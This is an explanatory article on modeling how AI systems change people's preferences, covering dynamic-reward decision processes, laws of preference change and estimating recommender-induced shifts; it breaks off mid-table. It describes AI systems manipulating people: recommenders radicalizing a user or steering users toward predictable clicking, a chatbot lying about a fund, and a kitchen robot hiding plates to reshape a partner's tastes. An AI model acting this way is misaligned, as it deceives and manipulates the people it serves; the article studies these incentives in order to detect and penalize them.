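# Modeling how AI systems change a person's preferences in sequential decision models

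## Decision models in which what a person wants can change

An AI system that acts on someone's behalf needs some account of what that person wants. In most technical work, this is a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen, with higher numbers for what the person likes better. The system is then trained to collect as much reward as possible. The reward function usually stays fixed throughout, but people's tastes, beliefs and aims change, and some of the change comes from the systems they use. For example, someone who starts using a video service to learn how to bake bread may, a year later, want things from it that they had never thought about before. In models of changing and influenceable preferences, what the person wants can change over time, and the system's own actions are among the causes.

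### The standard model and its fixed reward

These models extend the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard way to describe a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. For example, a controller might run the heating in a rented flat. Each hour, the flat is in a state s, either warm or cold, and the controller takes an action a, either running the boiler for an hour or leaving it off. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the hour by what the tenant thinks of the warmth and the fuel bill. States, actions, transitions and reward make up the tuple ⟨S, A, T, R⟩. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the probabilities in T depend only on the current state and action.

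A policy π is a rule that fixes which action the system takes in each situation. The horizon H is the number of future steps over which the reward counts. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected total,

E_π [ Σ R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ], with t running from 0 to H − 1,

where E_π stands for the average over chance when the system follows π.

The best action can depend on how far ahead the system plans. Suppose a warm hour is worth 3 to the tenant, heating a cold flat costs 4, and keeping a warm flat warm costs 1. From a cold start, the first hour of heating scores −1 and each later hour scores 2, while leaving the boiler off scores 0. The boiler should therefore stay off if only one hour counts, but run if two or more do. In the same way, a system that plans further ahead can do better by accepting a loss at first to change a person's opinion, if the changed opinion brings enough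 reward later.

The reward function R does not change over time, so a warm hour is worth 3 in both November and February. This suits a board game, because the rules fix the score. For a person, it is a simplifying assumption, and a very convenient one, because a single reward function can rank every policy, and in a finite problem at least one policy is optimal. Methods for aligning AI with people's wishes have mostly made this assumption, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Designers learn one reward function from people's feedback and then train the system to maximize it.

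A tenant who spends the winter at 17 degrees may have stopped minding by February. A controller that lowers the temperature a little each week saves fuel and ends up with a tenant who has no complaints. The tenant would score that winter differently in November than in February, but the MDP has a single fixed reward function and can represent only one of those scores.

### Adding a preference state

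Carroll and colleagues open with a case closer to current products. Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant cannot obey both instructions, and modeling Alice with a single reward function hides the choice between them.

Their model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process or DR-MDP, puts the change into the notation. It is a tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

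- S is the set of states of the world outside the person.
- Θ is the set of preference states θ that the person could come to have.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person moves to θ′, given where both stand now and what the system does.
- {R_θ(s, a, s′)} is a family of reward functions, one for each θ.

A preference state is whatever in the person fixes how they evaluate events at a given moment. Carroll and colleagues call it the "cognitive state", since beliefs and emotions can belong to it as well as preferences in the narrow sense. (What to count as part of θ is a hard question in its own right.)

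The transition function is joint over the world state and θ because each affects how the other changes. The system's action can change θ directly, as a persuasive message does, or change the world in a way that later changes θ. The person's current θ also affects the next state of the world, since people act on what they want. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which Θ has a single member.

In this definition, Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows T and every R_θ, which no real designer does. They see this as strengthening their case, because a difficulty that remains under full knowledge cannot come from a lack of data. They also limit Θ to preference states that at least one policy could bring about with nonzero probability, which excludes ideals a person might aspire to but never reach.

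In T, θ represents a fact about the person at a given moment. As the subscript of R, it specifies the point of view from which an event is scored, which need not be the person's current one. A single event therefore has one score for each member of Θ. Alice's burger on Friday night can be scored by the preferences she has when she orders it or by those she had in January, when she asked for help, even though she no longer holds them. People often make such judgements. Someone who is not being manipulated can rate a future in which they are happily manipulated as dreadful, and it would be odd to discard that rating because the manipulated person will feel fine.

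### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In one of Carroll and colleagues' toy cases, small enough to check by hand, a system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. The world outside Bob never changes, so S has one member. Bob has two possible preference states. He starts as "natural", and the content makes him "influenced", meaning a conspiracy theorist.

| Whose judgement | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
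|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

The system's action alone determines Bob's preferences at the next step. If the system shows him the content, he is influenced at the next step. If it does nothing, he is natural at the next step, however long he has been influenced. Real people don't abandon beliefs that quickly, but this simplification keeps the calculations short. Because the change takes effect one step after the action, Bob is still natural when he first sees the content.

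Each row applies every evening, whether Bob is natural or influenced at the time. Natural Bob assigns −100 to showing the content even when Bob already believes it, because he never wants to see such material, even if he comes to enjoy it. Influenced Bob always wants to see it, even if he later stops believing it.

Now let the system run for three evenings from Bob's natural start. The two constant policies produce these totals.

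| Policy | Natural Bob judges all three | Influenced Bob judges all three | Each evening's Bob judges that evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing every evening | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Show content every evening | −300 | 300 | 100 |

The events in each row are the same in every column, but the numbers differ because the judge changes. In the last column, natural Bob gives the content policy −100 on the first evening, and influenced Bob gives it 100 on each of the other two.

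Carroll and colleagues defend the four values as the sort of numbers a designer would get by asking a person, in each condition, to rate every possible event. A man who despises conspiracy theories might well report that he wants to be shown none, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and perhaps especially then. That makes the values plausible as reports, but it doesn't show that they measure anything a designer can add up across the two Bobs.

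### Normative ambiguity

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximizes the expected total of R_θ over the whole horizon, using the same θ at every step. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ in Θ.

Bob's case meets the definition because no policy is optimal for both natural Bob and influenced Bob. Switching any one evening from inaction to content lowers natural Bob's total by 110, so his only optimal policy is to do nothing every time. The same switch raises influenced Bob's total by 200, so his only optimal policy is to show the content every time. A compromise, such as showing the content on alternate evenings, is suboptimal for both.

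The test does not require comparing one Bob's numbers with the other's. If influenced Bob's row is divided by a thousand, he still ranks the policies in the same order, so the case remains just as ambiguous. The last column of the table is far more sensitive to this change, which lowers the content policy's score over the three evenings to −99.8, far below that of inaction. Any method that adds the two Bobs' numbers together assumes a common scale, which the model does not provide.

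Changing a person's preferences creates ambiguity about which policy is best only if the reachable preference states rank different policies first. If both versions of the person rank the same policy first, the designer can follow it without deciding whose judgement counts.

Because the definition uses the word "reachable", influenced Bob counts in the test if some policy would have produced him. This is slightly strange, since he counts even if the system never shows Bob anything and influenced Bob never exists. One could reasonably feel that a Bob whom only the system could have created deserves no say, but that is a moral view about where preferences come from, and it can't be derived from the tuple.

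Carroll and colleagues develop this point with a second example. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which energizes her, or leave her alone, which keeps her tired. Tired Diana rates being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100, while energized Diana rates being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100. Apart from the names, this problem is identical to Bob's, including the numbers. Yet many people who side with natural Bob will side with energized Diana, or at least hesitate. If both reactions are right, no general rule based only on states, actions, transitions and rewards can give the right answer in both cases.

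The paper acknowledges that the model may be incomplete and should perhaps include whatever makes Diana's case different from Bob's. But it questions whether designers could elicit all the morally relevant detail from people, especially as rewards. That doubt seems fair for open-ended products, but weaker for a narrow tool like a fitness app, where a designer can decide which version of Diana to serve and tell users.

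### Why putting θ into the state does not help

An ordinary MDP can represent changing preferences if its state includes them. The enlarged state is (s, θ), where θ is the person's preferences, and a single reward function can depend on both s and θ. This type of MDP is called a factored MDP. The designer still has to choose a reward for each event, and decide what it should be when natural Bob and influenced Bob disagree about it.

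Using the score that the person gives at each moment as the reward is tempting because it looks like mere bookkeeping, but it already chooses whose judgement counts. Under this objective, shown in the last column of the three-evening table, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist wins by 100 to 30. It is one of eight candidate objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare, and it is far from the safest. It also ignores θ′, the person's preference state after the event, and the factored MDP gives no reason to prefer the person's judgement before the event to their judgement after it.

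In an example that is harder to dismiss than Bob's, a person starts in an original preference state and values inaction at 5 and an influencing action at 0. The influencing action puts them in an altered state, in which they value inaction at 25 and the influencing action at 20. Inaction returns them to the original state. Both versions of the person prefer inaction, so there is no ambiguity about which action is better. Over two steps, doing nothing twice gives a moment-by-moment total of 5 + 5 = 10, while influencing first and then doing nothing gives 0 + 25 = 25. The enlarged MDP that maximizes this total therefore picks a policy that every version of the person ranks below doing nothing, because the altered version assigns higher values to both actions.

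Someone committed to the moment-by-moment total can reply that a higher total means a better life, so if the numbers are right, the person should be shifted. This assumes that rewards add up over time and that both versions of the person report them on the same scale, and philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. A related objection is that if natural Bob thinks conversion is so bad, his −100 should become more negative as the number of evenings at stake grows, until conversion no longer raises the total. But natural Bob would then be setting his numbers in response to influenced Bob's, and influenced Bob would be entitled to raise his own in return, and so on without end. The reply from Carroll and colleagues does not prove the moment-by-moment total wrong, but it shows that the total needs a defence, which a change of notation cannot provide.

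The designer might instead leave the entry open. The enlarged MDP then settles no more than the DR-MDP does, and its notation can express less. It has only one entry for the evening when influenced Bob watches the content, so it cannot also record what natural Bob thinks of that evening.

Carroll and colleagues also prove that, for any rule a designer chooses for scoring complete histories of the world and the person, there is an ordinary MDP with exactly the same optimal policies. This MDP stores the entire history in its state, gives no reward until the last step, and then gives the history's score as the reward. The designer can therefore always turn a changing-reward problem into a fixed-reward one after choosing a scoring rule, but the construction doesn't help with that choice.

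In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the economists Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed to treat tastes as stable over time and much the same in everyone. They explained why people who hear a lot of good music tend to want more of it by adding a stock of "consumption capital" to the model. Listening builds skill, which makes each further hour yield more appreciation, so people consume more of it. Heroin works the other way, since each use runs down the stock that future euphoria depends on. In the language of decision models, they put the person's history into the state and left the reward function unchanged. They defended this as the more fruitful way to explain behaviour, and for that purpose it may be. They also drew a conclusion about welfare, that a user who correctly foresees the harm and takes heroin anyway is better off than if somebody had prevented it. Because the model has only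 one utility function, it can't represent an earlier or later self whose preferences conflict with that choice.

### Where the models came from

Standard economic theory treats preferences as fixed and given from outside, as Jacobs (2016) notes in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, a survey of attempts to relax the assumption. Economists also use those preferences to measure welfare, so when tastes change, the measure changes too. Von Weizsäcker (1971) made an early attempt to do welfare economics with changing tastes in *Notes on endogenous change of tastes*. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2005) describes the problem as "a measuring rod that itself changes with the system". He recalls that the 1971 theorem covered only two goods, that many theorists thought it would not extend to more, and that nobody in economic theory followed it up until he generalized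 it himself. Recommender systems made the problem practical. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning learns by trial and error to increase its long-run total reward, which usually counts clicks or other engagement, and each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. By 2023, several researchers, including Carroll, had argued that such a system can gain by changing its users into people who click more. Assistants then widened the range of things a system might change, from taste in videos to health habits and beliefs. They also made it untenable to say simply that a system should leave people unchanged, since people often use tutoring systems and therapy chatbots in order to change.

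## Choosing what counts as a preference and how it moves

A designer who adopts the DR-MDP still has to decide what θ includes, how the transition function T represents people changing, and whether the person has some say in the change or merely undergoes it. These choices can determine whether serving someone breakfast counts as influencing them.

### What goes into θ

Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as the output of the best available reward-learning technique when it is run on that person to estimate how they would evaluate every possible event. This output is R_θ, where θ is the person's frame of mind at the time. If running the technique again a year later gives different numbers, the person's reward function has changed.

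Under this definition, θ includes tastes, moods, false beliefs and mistakes, because most reward-learning techniques cannot distinguish them. These techniques assume that people know all the relevant facts and pick each option with a probability that grows exponentially with its value. Under that assumption, a weak chess player appears to be trying to lose, and someone who swore off donuts and then ate one appears to have wanted it all along.

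Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it is strange to say someone's reward function has changed when they have only learned a fact or eaten a meal. But they doubt that anyone can remove every such factor, partly because earlier work showed that learning people's biases from their behaviour is impossible in general. Their definition therefore describes what a designer could actually obtain. Awkwardly, this means that switching to a better learning technique can produce a "preference change" in a person who has not changed.

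Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give these ingredients separate variables:

- x is the state of the world, including the person's circumstances.
- θ is the person's preferences, in several layers.
- b is what the person believes about x.
- a is the system's action.
- m is the interaction design, meaning how the system presents information, frames options or asks for input.

A joint transition function gives the probability of the next x, θ and b, given all five current values. The layers in θ run from short-term wants to practical goals, then to long-term commitments, such as a sense of who one is, and finally to abstract values. A student might want to watch one more video at midnight before an exam, even though her goal is to pass and she thinks of herself as conscientious. If she watches it, a model that learns a single reward function from her clicks records only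 that she wanted the video.

The variable m separates designers' choices from the trained policy's actions. If a video service switches on autoplay and viewers' tastes narrow, an analyst can ask how much those tastes would have narrowed under the same ranking policy without autoplay. The analyst can't ask this in a model with a single action variable, because that variable combines ranking and autoplay.

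### A deceived person and a full one

Suppose Ruth wants to keep her savings safe. A chatbot tells her, falsely, that the government insures a certain fund, and she asks to buy it. A reward-learning technique would have scored the purchase at −10 before the lie and would score it at 10 afterwards. If θ contains everything, including her beliefs, this change looks the same as a new taste for risk. The case is also normatively ambiguous, since the policy Ruth ranks first changes after the lie and nothing in the model shows that she was misinformed.

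If the model represents beliefs with a separate variable b, then b has changed and θ has not. Ruth still wants safety, and the purchase still scores badly when the designer evaluates it against the facts. Carroll and colleagues also suggest that a designer could score events as the person would if their beliefs were correct. Kanwal and Tran go further and propose a constraint that rules out any policy expected to worsen the factual errors behind people's preferences. They draw on their earlier research, which found that students' educational preferences rested partly on inaccurate folk theories and shifted once the students had better information.

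Beliefs and preferences can be hard to tell apart in practice, even when a model gives them separate symbols. Ruth's purchase could come from a cautious person with a false belief or a risk-taker with a true one. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by correcting any false belief and seeing whether Ruth cancels. This test works less well when a belief has had years to affect the person's other beliefs and preferences. Someone who gave up fishing after deciding that fish feel pain may not resume on hearing contrary evidence, because they may have lost interest by then. Kanwal and Tran limit their constraint to factual errors, exclude moral disagreement, and warn that even judgements of factual error can be uncertain.

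Suppose a person rates a meal at 10 when he is hungry and at −5 when he has just eaten and is full. Going without a meal scores 0 in either state. He starts out hungry, and a kitchen assistant has two chances to serve him.

If hunger is part of θ, two meals in a row are worth 20 under the hungry state's reward function and −10 under the full state's. Serving twice is best under the first function and never serving is best under the second, so breakfast is normatively ambiguous. The meal itself also counts as a preference shift, so penalizing such shifts gives the assistant a reason to leave people hungry. If hunger is part of the world state instead, a single reward function gives 10 for a meal when the person is hungry and −5 when he is full. Serving him once is then unambiguously the best plan.

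Moving θ into the state works for hunger, though it did not settle Bob's case, because the man accepts the same rule whether he is hungry or full, which is to serve food when he is hungry. Natural Bob rejects the corresponding rule because he does not want to see conspiracy content even when he believes it. A factor can safely go into the world state if the person would accept the same rule in every condition.

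Hunger usually passes this test, but not always. In January, Alice asked her assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food, however much she later wanted it. Her craving belongs in θ because she disagrees, when ordering, with her January view of how to treat it. Kanwal and Tran don't settle where hunger belongs. They cite it as evidence that preferences change, but their x also covers the person's context, so a modeler could put hunger in x or θ.

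Moods cause a similar problem. In another of Carroll and colleagues' toy cases, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. An AI system can raise his target to three or four by making him anxious about dehydration. The model uses θ for his target and assumes that anxiety accompanies a higher one, so it cannot represent a Charlie who calmly aims for three after talking to his doctor. A separate variable for mood would distinguish him from a frightened Charlie with the same target.

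Every extra variable is another thing that nobody observes directly. Kanwal and Tran accept this and present their framework as a sketch, leaving open exactly which layers to include and how to measure them. A sensible compromise is to add separate variables only for the factors that a particular system could exploit. A model of a chatbot that gives people information needs a variable for their beliefs. A model of a music player can probably do without one, though it may well need a variable for boredom.

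### Drifting toward what one already likes

Once designers have chosen what θ represents, they must specify how T changes it. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) distinguishes two broad ways to get this rule. Designers can learn it from data or borrow it from existing models, many of which describe how people's opinions change when they talk to each other.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, borrowed theirs from research on polarization. They represent a person's tastes as an arrow p of length 1 and each item as another arrow q of length 1. Each dimension might stand for a genre or a theme. The person's liking for the item is the inner product p·q, which runs from −1 when the arrows point in opposite directions to 1 when they coincide. After the person consumes the item, their tastes become

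p + η (p·q) q, rescaled to length 1,

where η sets how impressionable the person is. The psychological idea is biased assimilation, in which people who agree with something move closer to it and people who disagree move further away.

Suppose η is 1 and a viewer's liking for cookery videos starts at 0.5. Three videos raise it to about 0.76, 0.92 and 0.98. After the same three videos, a liking that starts at −0.5 falls to about −0.98, and one that starts at exactly 0 stays at 0.

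Under this law, a recommender can easily earn high ratings, because any item that a person likes slightly becomes a favourite if the system keeps showing it. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the total shortfall from perfect ratings stays below a fixed limit, however long the system runs. If everyone watches the same item, people split into two camps. If each person gets the item closest to their own tastes, people with similar tastes converge on the same item and lose the differences they started with, which Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse". They also analyse a version in which people become less impressionable over time, and find that tastes still converge on the item, but more slowly.

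The law leaves out boredom. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people soon tire of very similar recommendations, which is the opposite of the feedback in the law. The rescaling also keeps p at length 1, so a viewer can swap one interest for another but can never lose interest in videos altogether.

### Exposure, conditioning, adaptation and experience

Other laws of preference change come from psychology. Curmei and colleagues (2022), cited in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, built three models of user preferences on mere exposure, conditioning and hedonic adaptation. Each effect has a simple version that is easy to compare with biased assimilation.

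Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. If ℓ is a person's liking for an item, again between −1 and 1, a simple rule is

ℓ′ = ℓ + α(1 − ℓ),

where α is the speed of change. With α at 0.2, an advertising jingle that starts at −0.5 rises to −0.2 after one hearing and 0.04 after two. Biased assimilation would have pushed it further down. The two laws therefore disagree about the direction of change whenever a person dislikes what they see.

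In conditioning, the change depends on how the experience turned out, so people return to things that rewarded them and avoid things that did not. A simple rule updates a person's liking ℓ to ℓ′ = ℓ + α(e − m), where e is how good the experience was and m is how good the person expected it to be. The same mediocre video can then raise someone's liking after a run of terrible videos and lower it after a run of excellent ones. A system could exploit this by surrounding its good items with bad ones.

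Hedonic adaptation changes the expectation m. The person reacts to the gap e − m, and m gradually moves toward whatever they are getting. This could explain the tenant who stopped minding 17 degrees. If he is used to 20 degrees, 17 is at first 3 degrees too cold for him. If the gap halves every week, it is under 0.4 degrees after three weeks. Pleasures fade in the same way, so a better flat or a better feed makes him happier only for a while.

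Stigler and Becker's consumption capital can also serve as a law of change, although they introduced it to explain behavior without one. A stock K of past experience might follow K′ = (1 − d)K + h, where K′ is next week's stock, h is this week's hours of listening, and d is the share of the stock that fades each week. Tastes stay fixed, so normative ambiguity cannot arise. A listener may put up with dull lessons now to enjoy listening more later. Under the drift laws, people don't look ahead, so they never make this trade.

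### People who choose their preferences

In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021), the economists Bernheim and colleagues let people choose their own preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, adapted the theory to simulate users who adopt preferences that suit what they expect to see. A user with current preferences u gives each candidate u′ the value

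V(u′) = λ × (value of the next item according to u) + (1 − λ) × (value of the next item according to u′).

The probability of adopting u′ grows exponentially with V(u′), so users tend toward convenient preferences without always adopting the most convenient ones. The weight λ was 0.9 for the simulated users. The paper calls λ "mindset flexibility", which is confusing because a higher λ gives more weight to the preferences the user already has.

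Suppose Omar values a documentary at 6 and a game show at 2. If he became a game-show fan, he would value a game show at 8. If he expects both to be available, staying as he is means watching documentaries, which is worth 6. Converting means watching game shows, which is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6, so he is likely to stay. If he expects only game shows, staying is worth 2 and converting is still worth 2.6. The recommender has made converting the higher-valued option by removing the documentaries, without persuading him of anything.

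This example assumes that Omar picks what to watch using his new preferences. But in the 2022 paper's formula, the next item is drawn at random from the feed he expects, whatever preferences he adopts. The first term is then the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Read literally, the formula has no trade-off between old and new preferences, and λ only affects how strongly users favour convenience.

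This law depends heavily on users' expectations, and the simulated users expect future feeds to exaggerate the current one. The paper attributes this to availability bias, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily it comes to mind. The simulation cubes each type's share of the current feed and rescales the results to add up to one, so a user whose feed has 60% game shows expects about 77% in future feeds.

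Omar's case makes it hard to accept that choosing a preference always makes it one's own rather than something the system imposed. He chooses sensibly, but he makes that choice because of what the recommender withheld. To call the resulting preference his own, one would also have to think his options were fair, which the formula does not measure.

### People who steer the system

A person can also change their behaviour to influence the system while their preferences stay the same. Suppose Lena knows that her video service treats each click as a request for more of the same. Tonight, a celebrity clip is worth 3 to her and a lecture is worth 2. If she clicks the clip, tomorrow's feed will be full of gossip and worth 1. If she clicks the lecture, tomorrow's feed will be worth 4. Over the two days, clicking the lecture is worth 6 and clicking the clip is worth 4, so the lecture is the better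 choice even though she would enjoy the clip more tonight.

An analyst who assumes that people click whatever they currently like best will conclude that Lena prefers lectures. If she later finds a private mode that does not affect her recommendations, she will start clicking the celebrity clips. The analyst will then infer a large preference shift, though her tastes have not changed. In Kanwal and Tran's notation, the change belongs in b, because Lena's belief about what the service does with her clicks has changed.

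With strategic users, the problem becomes a game, because the service's best policy and the users' best way of clicking depend on each other. The usual solution is an equilibrium, a pair of rules that neither side can improve by changing its own rule alone. This assumes that Lena understands the recommender fairly well, which is a demanding assumption, since even its engineers may not fully understand it. Most people probably have a few rough theories about their feed and act on them occasionally. Alice was also being strategic in January, but she was trying to outmaneuver herself rather than the recommender.

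### A robot that hides the plates

In the cooking game, the rule for how preferences change operates through ordinary work. Carroll and colleagues adapted the game from a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* used in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023). A human and a robot share a kitchen, where they put onions into pots, wait for the soup to cook, fetch plates and deliver the soup. Each dish takes three onions and one plate, and earns 25 points.

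In Carroll and colleagues' version, the human also cares about which job he does. His preference state θ lies between 0 and 1. He gets θ extra points for each onion he puts in a pot and 1 − θ for each plate of soup he delivers. Doing a job makes him like it more:

- After an onion, θ becomes (1 + θ)/2.
- After a plate, θ becomes θ/2.

Suppose the person starts at θ = 0, caring only about plates. If the robot handles the onions and he delivers the soup, θ stays at 0 and he gets 1 extra point per dish. If the robot instead blocks the plates, he still wants the 25 points, so he starts on the onions and the robot delivers the soup. The first onion moves θ to 0.5, the second to 0.75 and the third to 0.875, so he comes to like a job he took up only because the robot blocked the plates.

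Whether the robot benefits from blocking depends on whose score it maximizes. Suppose it maximizes his enjoyment as he feels it at the time. The first three onions bring him 0, 0.5 and 0.75 extra points, for a total of 1.25, and the next three bring about 2.78. Over two dishes, he gets about 4.03 extra points from onions, compared with 2 from plates, and the gap approaches 2 points per dish as θ approaches 1. These totals assume that the kitchen works equally fast with or without blocking. If blocking makes the team deliver one fewer dish, the robot needs more than a dozen further dishes to make up the 25 points lost.

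A robot that maximizes a person's original preferences can have an incentive to stop those preferences from changing. Carroll and colleagues imagine the person wandering into a corner of the kitchen where there are onions. Carrying one back would take almost no effort and help the score, but it would also move his preference parameter θ to 0.5. He might then want to share the work differently and deliver fewer plates, which counts as a loss by his original preferences. The robot therefore gains by keeping him away from the onions, even when an onion would help the team.

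In both cases, the robot changes what the human can do without lying or arguing. He responds sensibly, and his taste changes as a result. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* suggests how a system might discover such tactics without seeing a complete example. Recordings of people playing together might never show one player passing another a plate, but some might show a player leaving a plate on a counter, and others a player picking up a plate nearby. A system could combine the two and learn to get its partner to serve the soup. That paper is about influencing what people do, and Carroll and colleagues added the change in taste.

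The rule is a rough model of human psychology. An onion moves the human furthest when he starts at 0, where his preference for plates is strongest. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that suggests the opposite, since choices seem to change people's preferences most often when those preferences are weak or uncertain. The rule also weights the latest task heavily. If he does the whole job alone, handling three onions and then a plate, θ eventually swings between about 0.93 and 0.47 with every dish. Something that changes that much within minutes looks more like a mood than a taste, and a careful modeler might leave it out of θ.

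### How a wrong law shows up in data

The laws often agree on the kind of data that companies already have. In their simple forms, they make these predictions:

| Law | Repeating a liked item | Repeating a disliked item | After a long break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased assimilation | Liking grows | Dislike grows | No change |
| Mere exposure | Liking grows | Dislike turns into liking | No change |
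| Conditioning | Liking grows until expectations catch up | Dislike grows until expectations catch up | No change |
| Hedonic adaptation | Enjoyment fades | Discomfort fades | The original reaction returns |
| Stock of experience, as with music | Enjoyment grows | Enjoyment grows with skill | Enjoyment falls back |

A recommender that works well mostly shows people things they like, so biased assimilation and mere exposure can fit its records equally well. The two laws make opposite predictions for a new system that shows people more of what they dislike, and a good fit to the old records does not show which prediction is right.

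Forecast errors that follow a pattern suggest that the law is wrong, while errors scattered evenly across users and dates are more likely to be noise. If viewers get bored but the designer assumes biased assimilation, the forecasts will be roughly right for the first few cookery videos and then overshoot by more with each repetition. If tastes depend on a stock of experience, a drift law will overestimate how much people enjoy their old favourites after a month away.

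A forecast can also fail because the choice model, the assumed rule linking preferences to choices, is wrong. In simulations, Carroll and colleagues gave their 2022 estimation method a wrong choice model, and it predicted choices in unseen records less accurately. This drop in accuracy is useful because a company can observe choices but not preferences. However, the result does not test the law of change, and a wrong law could also make the predictions less accurate.

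Even perfect predictions of a person's choices can leave their preferences uncertain, because, as the same paper notes, different estimates of those preferences can imply exactly the same choices. In its choice model, the probability of picking an item depends on the person's liking for it multiplied by a number for how consistently they choose, so doubling the liking and halving the consistency leaves the probability unchanged. A viewer who starts clicking on football every time may like football more, or may just be choosing less randomly.

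Experiments can distinguish between laws of preference change that ordinary records cannot tell apart. If people choose convenient preferences, announcing that a feed will soon change should start to move their tastes before they see any new content, which none of the simple drift laws predicts. If people are acting strategically, telling them that their clicks will not affect future recommendations should immediately change what they click. Repeatedly showing people something they dislike would distinguish biased assimilation from mere exposure, but it would also change the participants, and under biased assimilation they would end up disliking it even more.

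## Estimating preference shifts from interaction records

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to estimate how a new recommender would change people's preferences before a company launches it. Their method uses the company's records of what each person saw and chose under earlier recommenders to learn how preferences change, then simulates the new one. Earlier simulations mostly relied on rules for preference change that researchers wrote by hand. The 2022 method still requires the designer to assume how preferences produce choices.

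### From records to a forecast

Each user's record is a series of slates (the lists of items the recommender showed) and the item the user picked from each. The user's preferences at each step are an unobserved vector u. As in Dean and Morgenstern's model, an item x is worth u·x to the user. The user's other mental states, such as what they expect the feed to contain next, also affect how u changes. The method does not model these explicitly and relies on the user's history for information about them.

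The assumed choice model is a logit, in which the probability of picking x from a slate is proportional to

e^(β u·x),

where β measures how consistently people follow their tastes. At β = 0 they pick at random, and at a very high β they almost always take their favourite.

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, takes the slates and picks so far as input and outputs a belief about the user's next preferences, which assigns a probability to each vector u. Suppose it gives a 70% chance that the user is a football fan, who would click a match clip 90% of the time, and a 30% chance that she is a cooking fan, who would click it 20% of the time. The predicted click rate is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Training adjusts the network to give higher probability to the picks users actually made. Because the training data don't include true preferences, the network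 learns whatever beliefs predict choices well under the assumed choice model, which converts those beliefs into click rates.

To forecast the effect of a new recommender on an existing user, a program repeats four steps:

1. The network reads the user's record and outputs a belief about the next preferences.
2. The new recommender chooses a slate based on the same record.
3. The program draws a pick at random, using the predicted probabilities.
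4. It adds the slate and the pick to the record.

One run gives one possible future, and the average over many runs is the forecast.

This procedure starts from the user as they are today, after the old recommender may already have changed their preferences. To measure an induced shift, the designer needs to know how the same person's preferences would have developed under the baseline policy from the beginning. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a second network to estimate a user's initial preferences from their later choices. A third network predicts how those initial preferences would have changed under a different recommender. This loses some accuracy because the second network estimates only the user's initial preferences, not the rest of their initial state of mind.

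### A test with known preferences

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who followed the chosen-preferences law, because nobody can compare an estimate with a real person's true preferences. Each user's preferences were a direction on a circle, which can be pictured as a wheel of topics. These preferences started near 130 degrees, with a standard deviation of 20 degrees.

The users' consistency β depended on their position on the circle, with peaks of 1 at 80 degrees and 4 at 270 degrees. When offered one item that matches their taste exactly and another at a right angle to it, users at 80 degrees pick the match 73% of the time, and users at 270 degrees pick it 98% of the time. A recommender can therefore get more engagement by moving users to 270 degrees, where their choices are easier to predict.

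The data consisted of 10,000 records of ten steps each, 7,500 for training and the rest for checking. In half of the records, the recommender chose at random among slates that each concentrated on one type of content. In the other half, it showed an even mix of all types 80% of the time and a random concentrated slate otherwise.

The benchmark was exact inference, which calculates the correct belief from full knowledge of how the users change, so no method can do better with the same records. The network came close to it, although it knew only the slates, the picks and the choice model. It also stayed close when the researchers gave it a somewhat wrong choice model, though larger errors made the estimates worse. The wrong model was still a logit, with incorrect values of β around the circle, so the test provides little evidence about people who don't choose by a logit.

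The researchers then used the network to forecast how 1,000 users would change under a purely random recommender, which was absent from the training data. The forecast resembled the true drift. This was a fairly easy case, because half of the training records came from a recommender that showed the same even mix most of the time. Predictions of how particular users would have changed under the random recommender were somewhat less accurate.

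The method worked less well for a recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximize engagement, which drove users strongly away from their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues scored these users' choices using two other sets of preferences and compared the true scores with the network's estimates. They did the same for a recommender trained with a penalty on preference shifts.

| Recommender | Whose preferences score the picks | True score | Estimated score |
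|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | Users' initial preferences | −0.08 | 1.28 |
| Engagement only | Preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 2.05 |
| With penalty | Users' initial preferences | 6.21 | 5.57 |
| With penalty | Preferences under random recommendations | 4.57 | 3.88 |

The estimates rank the two recommenders correctly. But the errors are larger for the recommender that changed people's preferences more, and they make it look better than it was. A company using a fixed cutoff of zero would have wrongly passed it on both scores.

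### Stronger tastes or steadier choices

Suppose a service repeatedly offers Maya a football clip and a cooking clip. In March she clicks football two times in three, and in June four times in five. With two items, the logit gives

probability of football = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is how much more she likes football than cooking. The odds of football are e^(βd). They rose from 2 to 4, so βd rose from 0.69 to 1.39. At least two explanations fit:

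| Explanation | β in March | d in March | β in June | d in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
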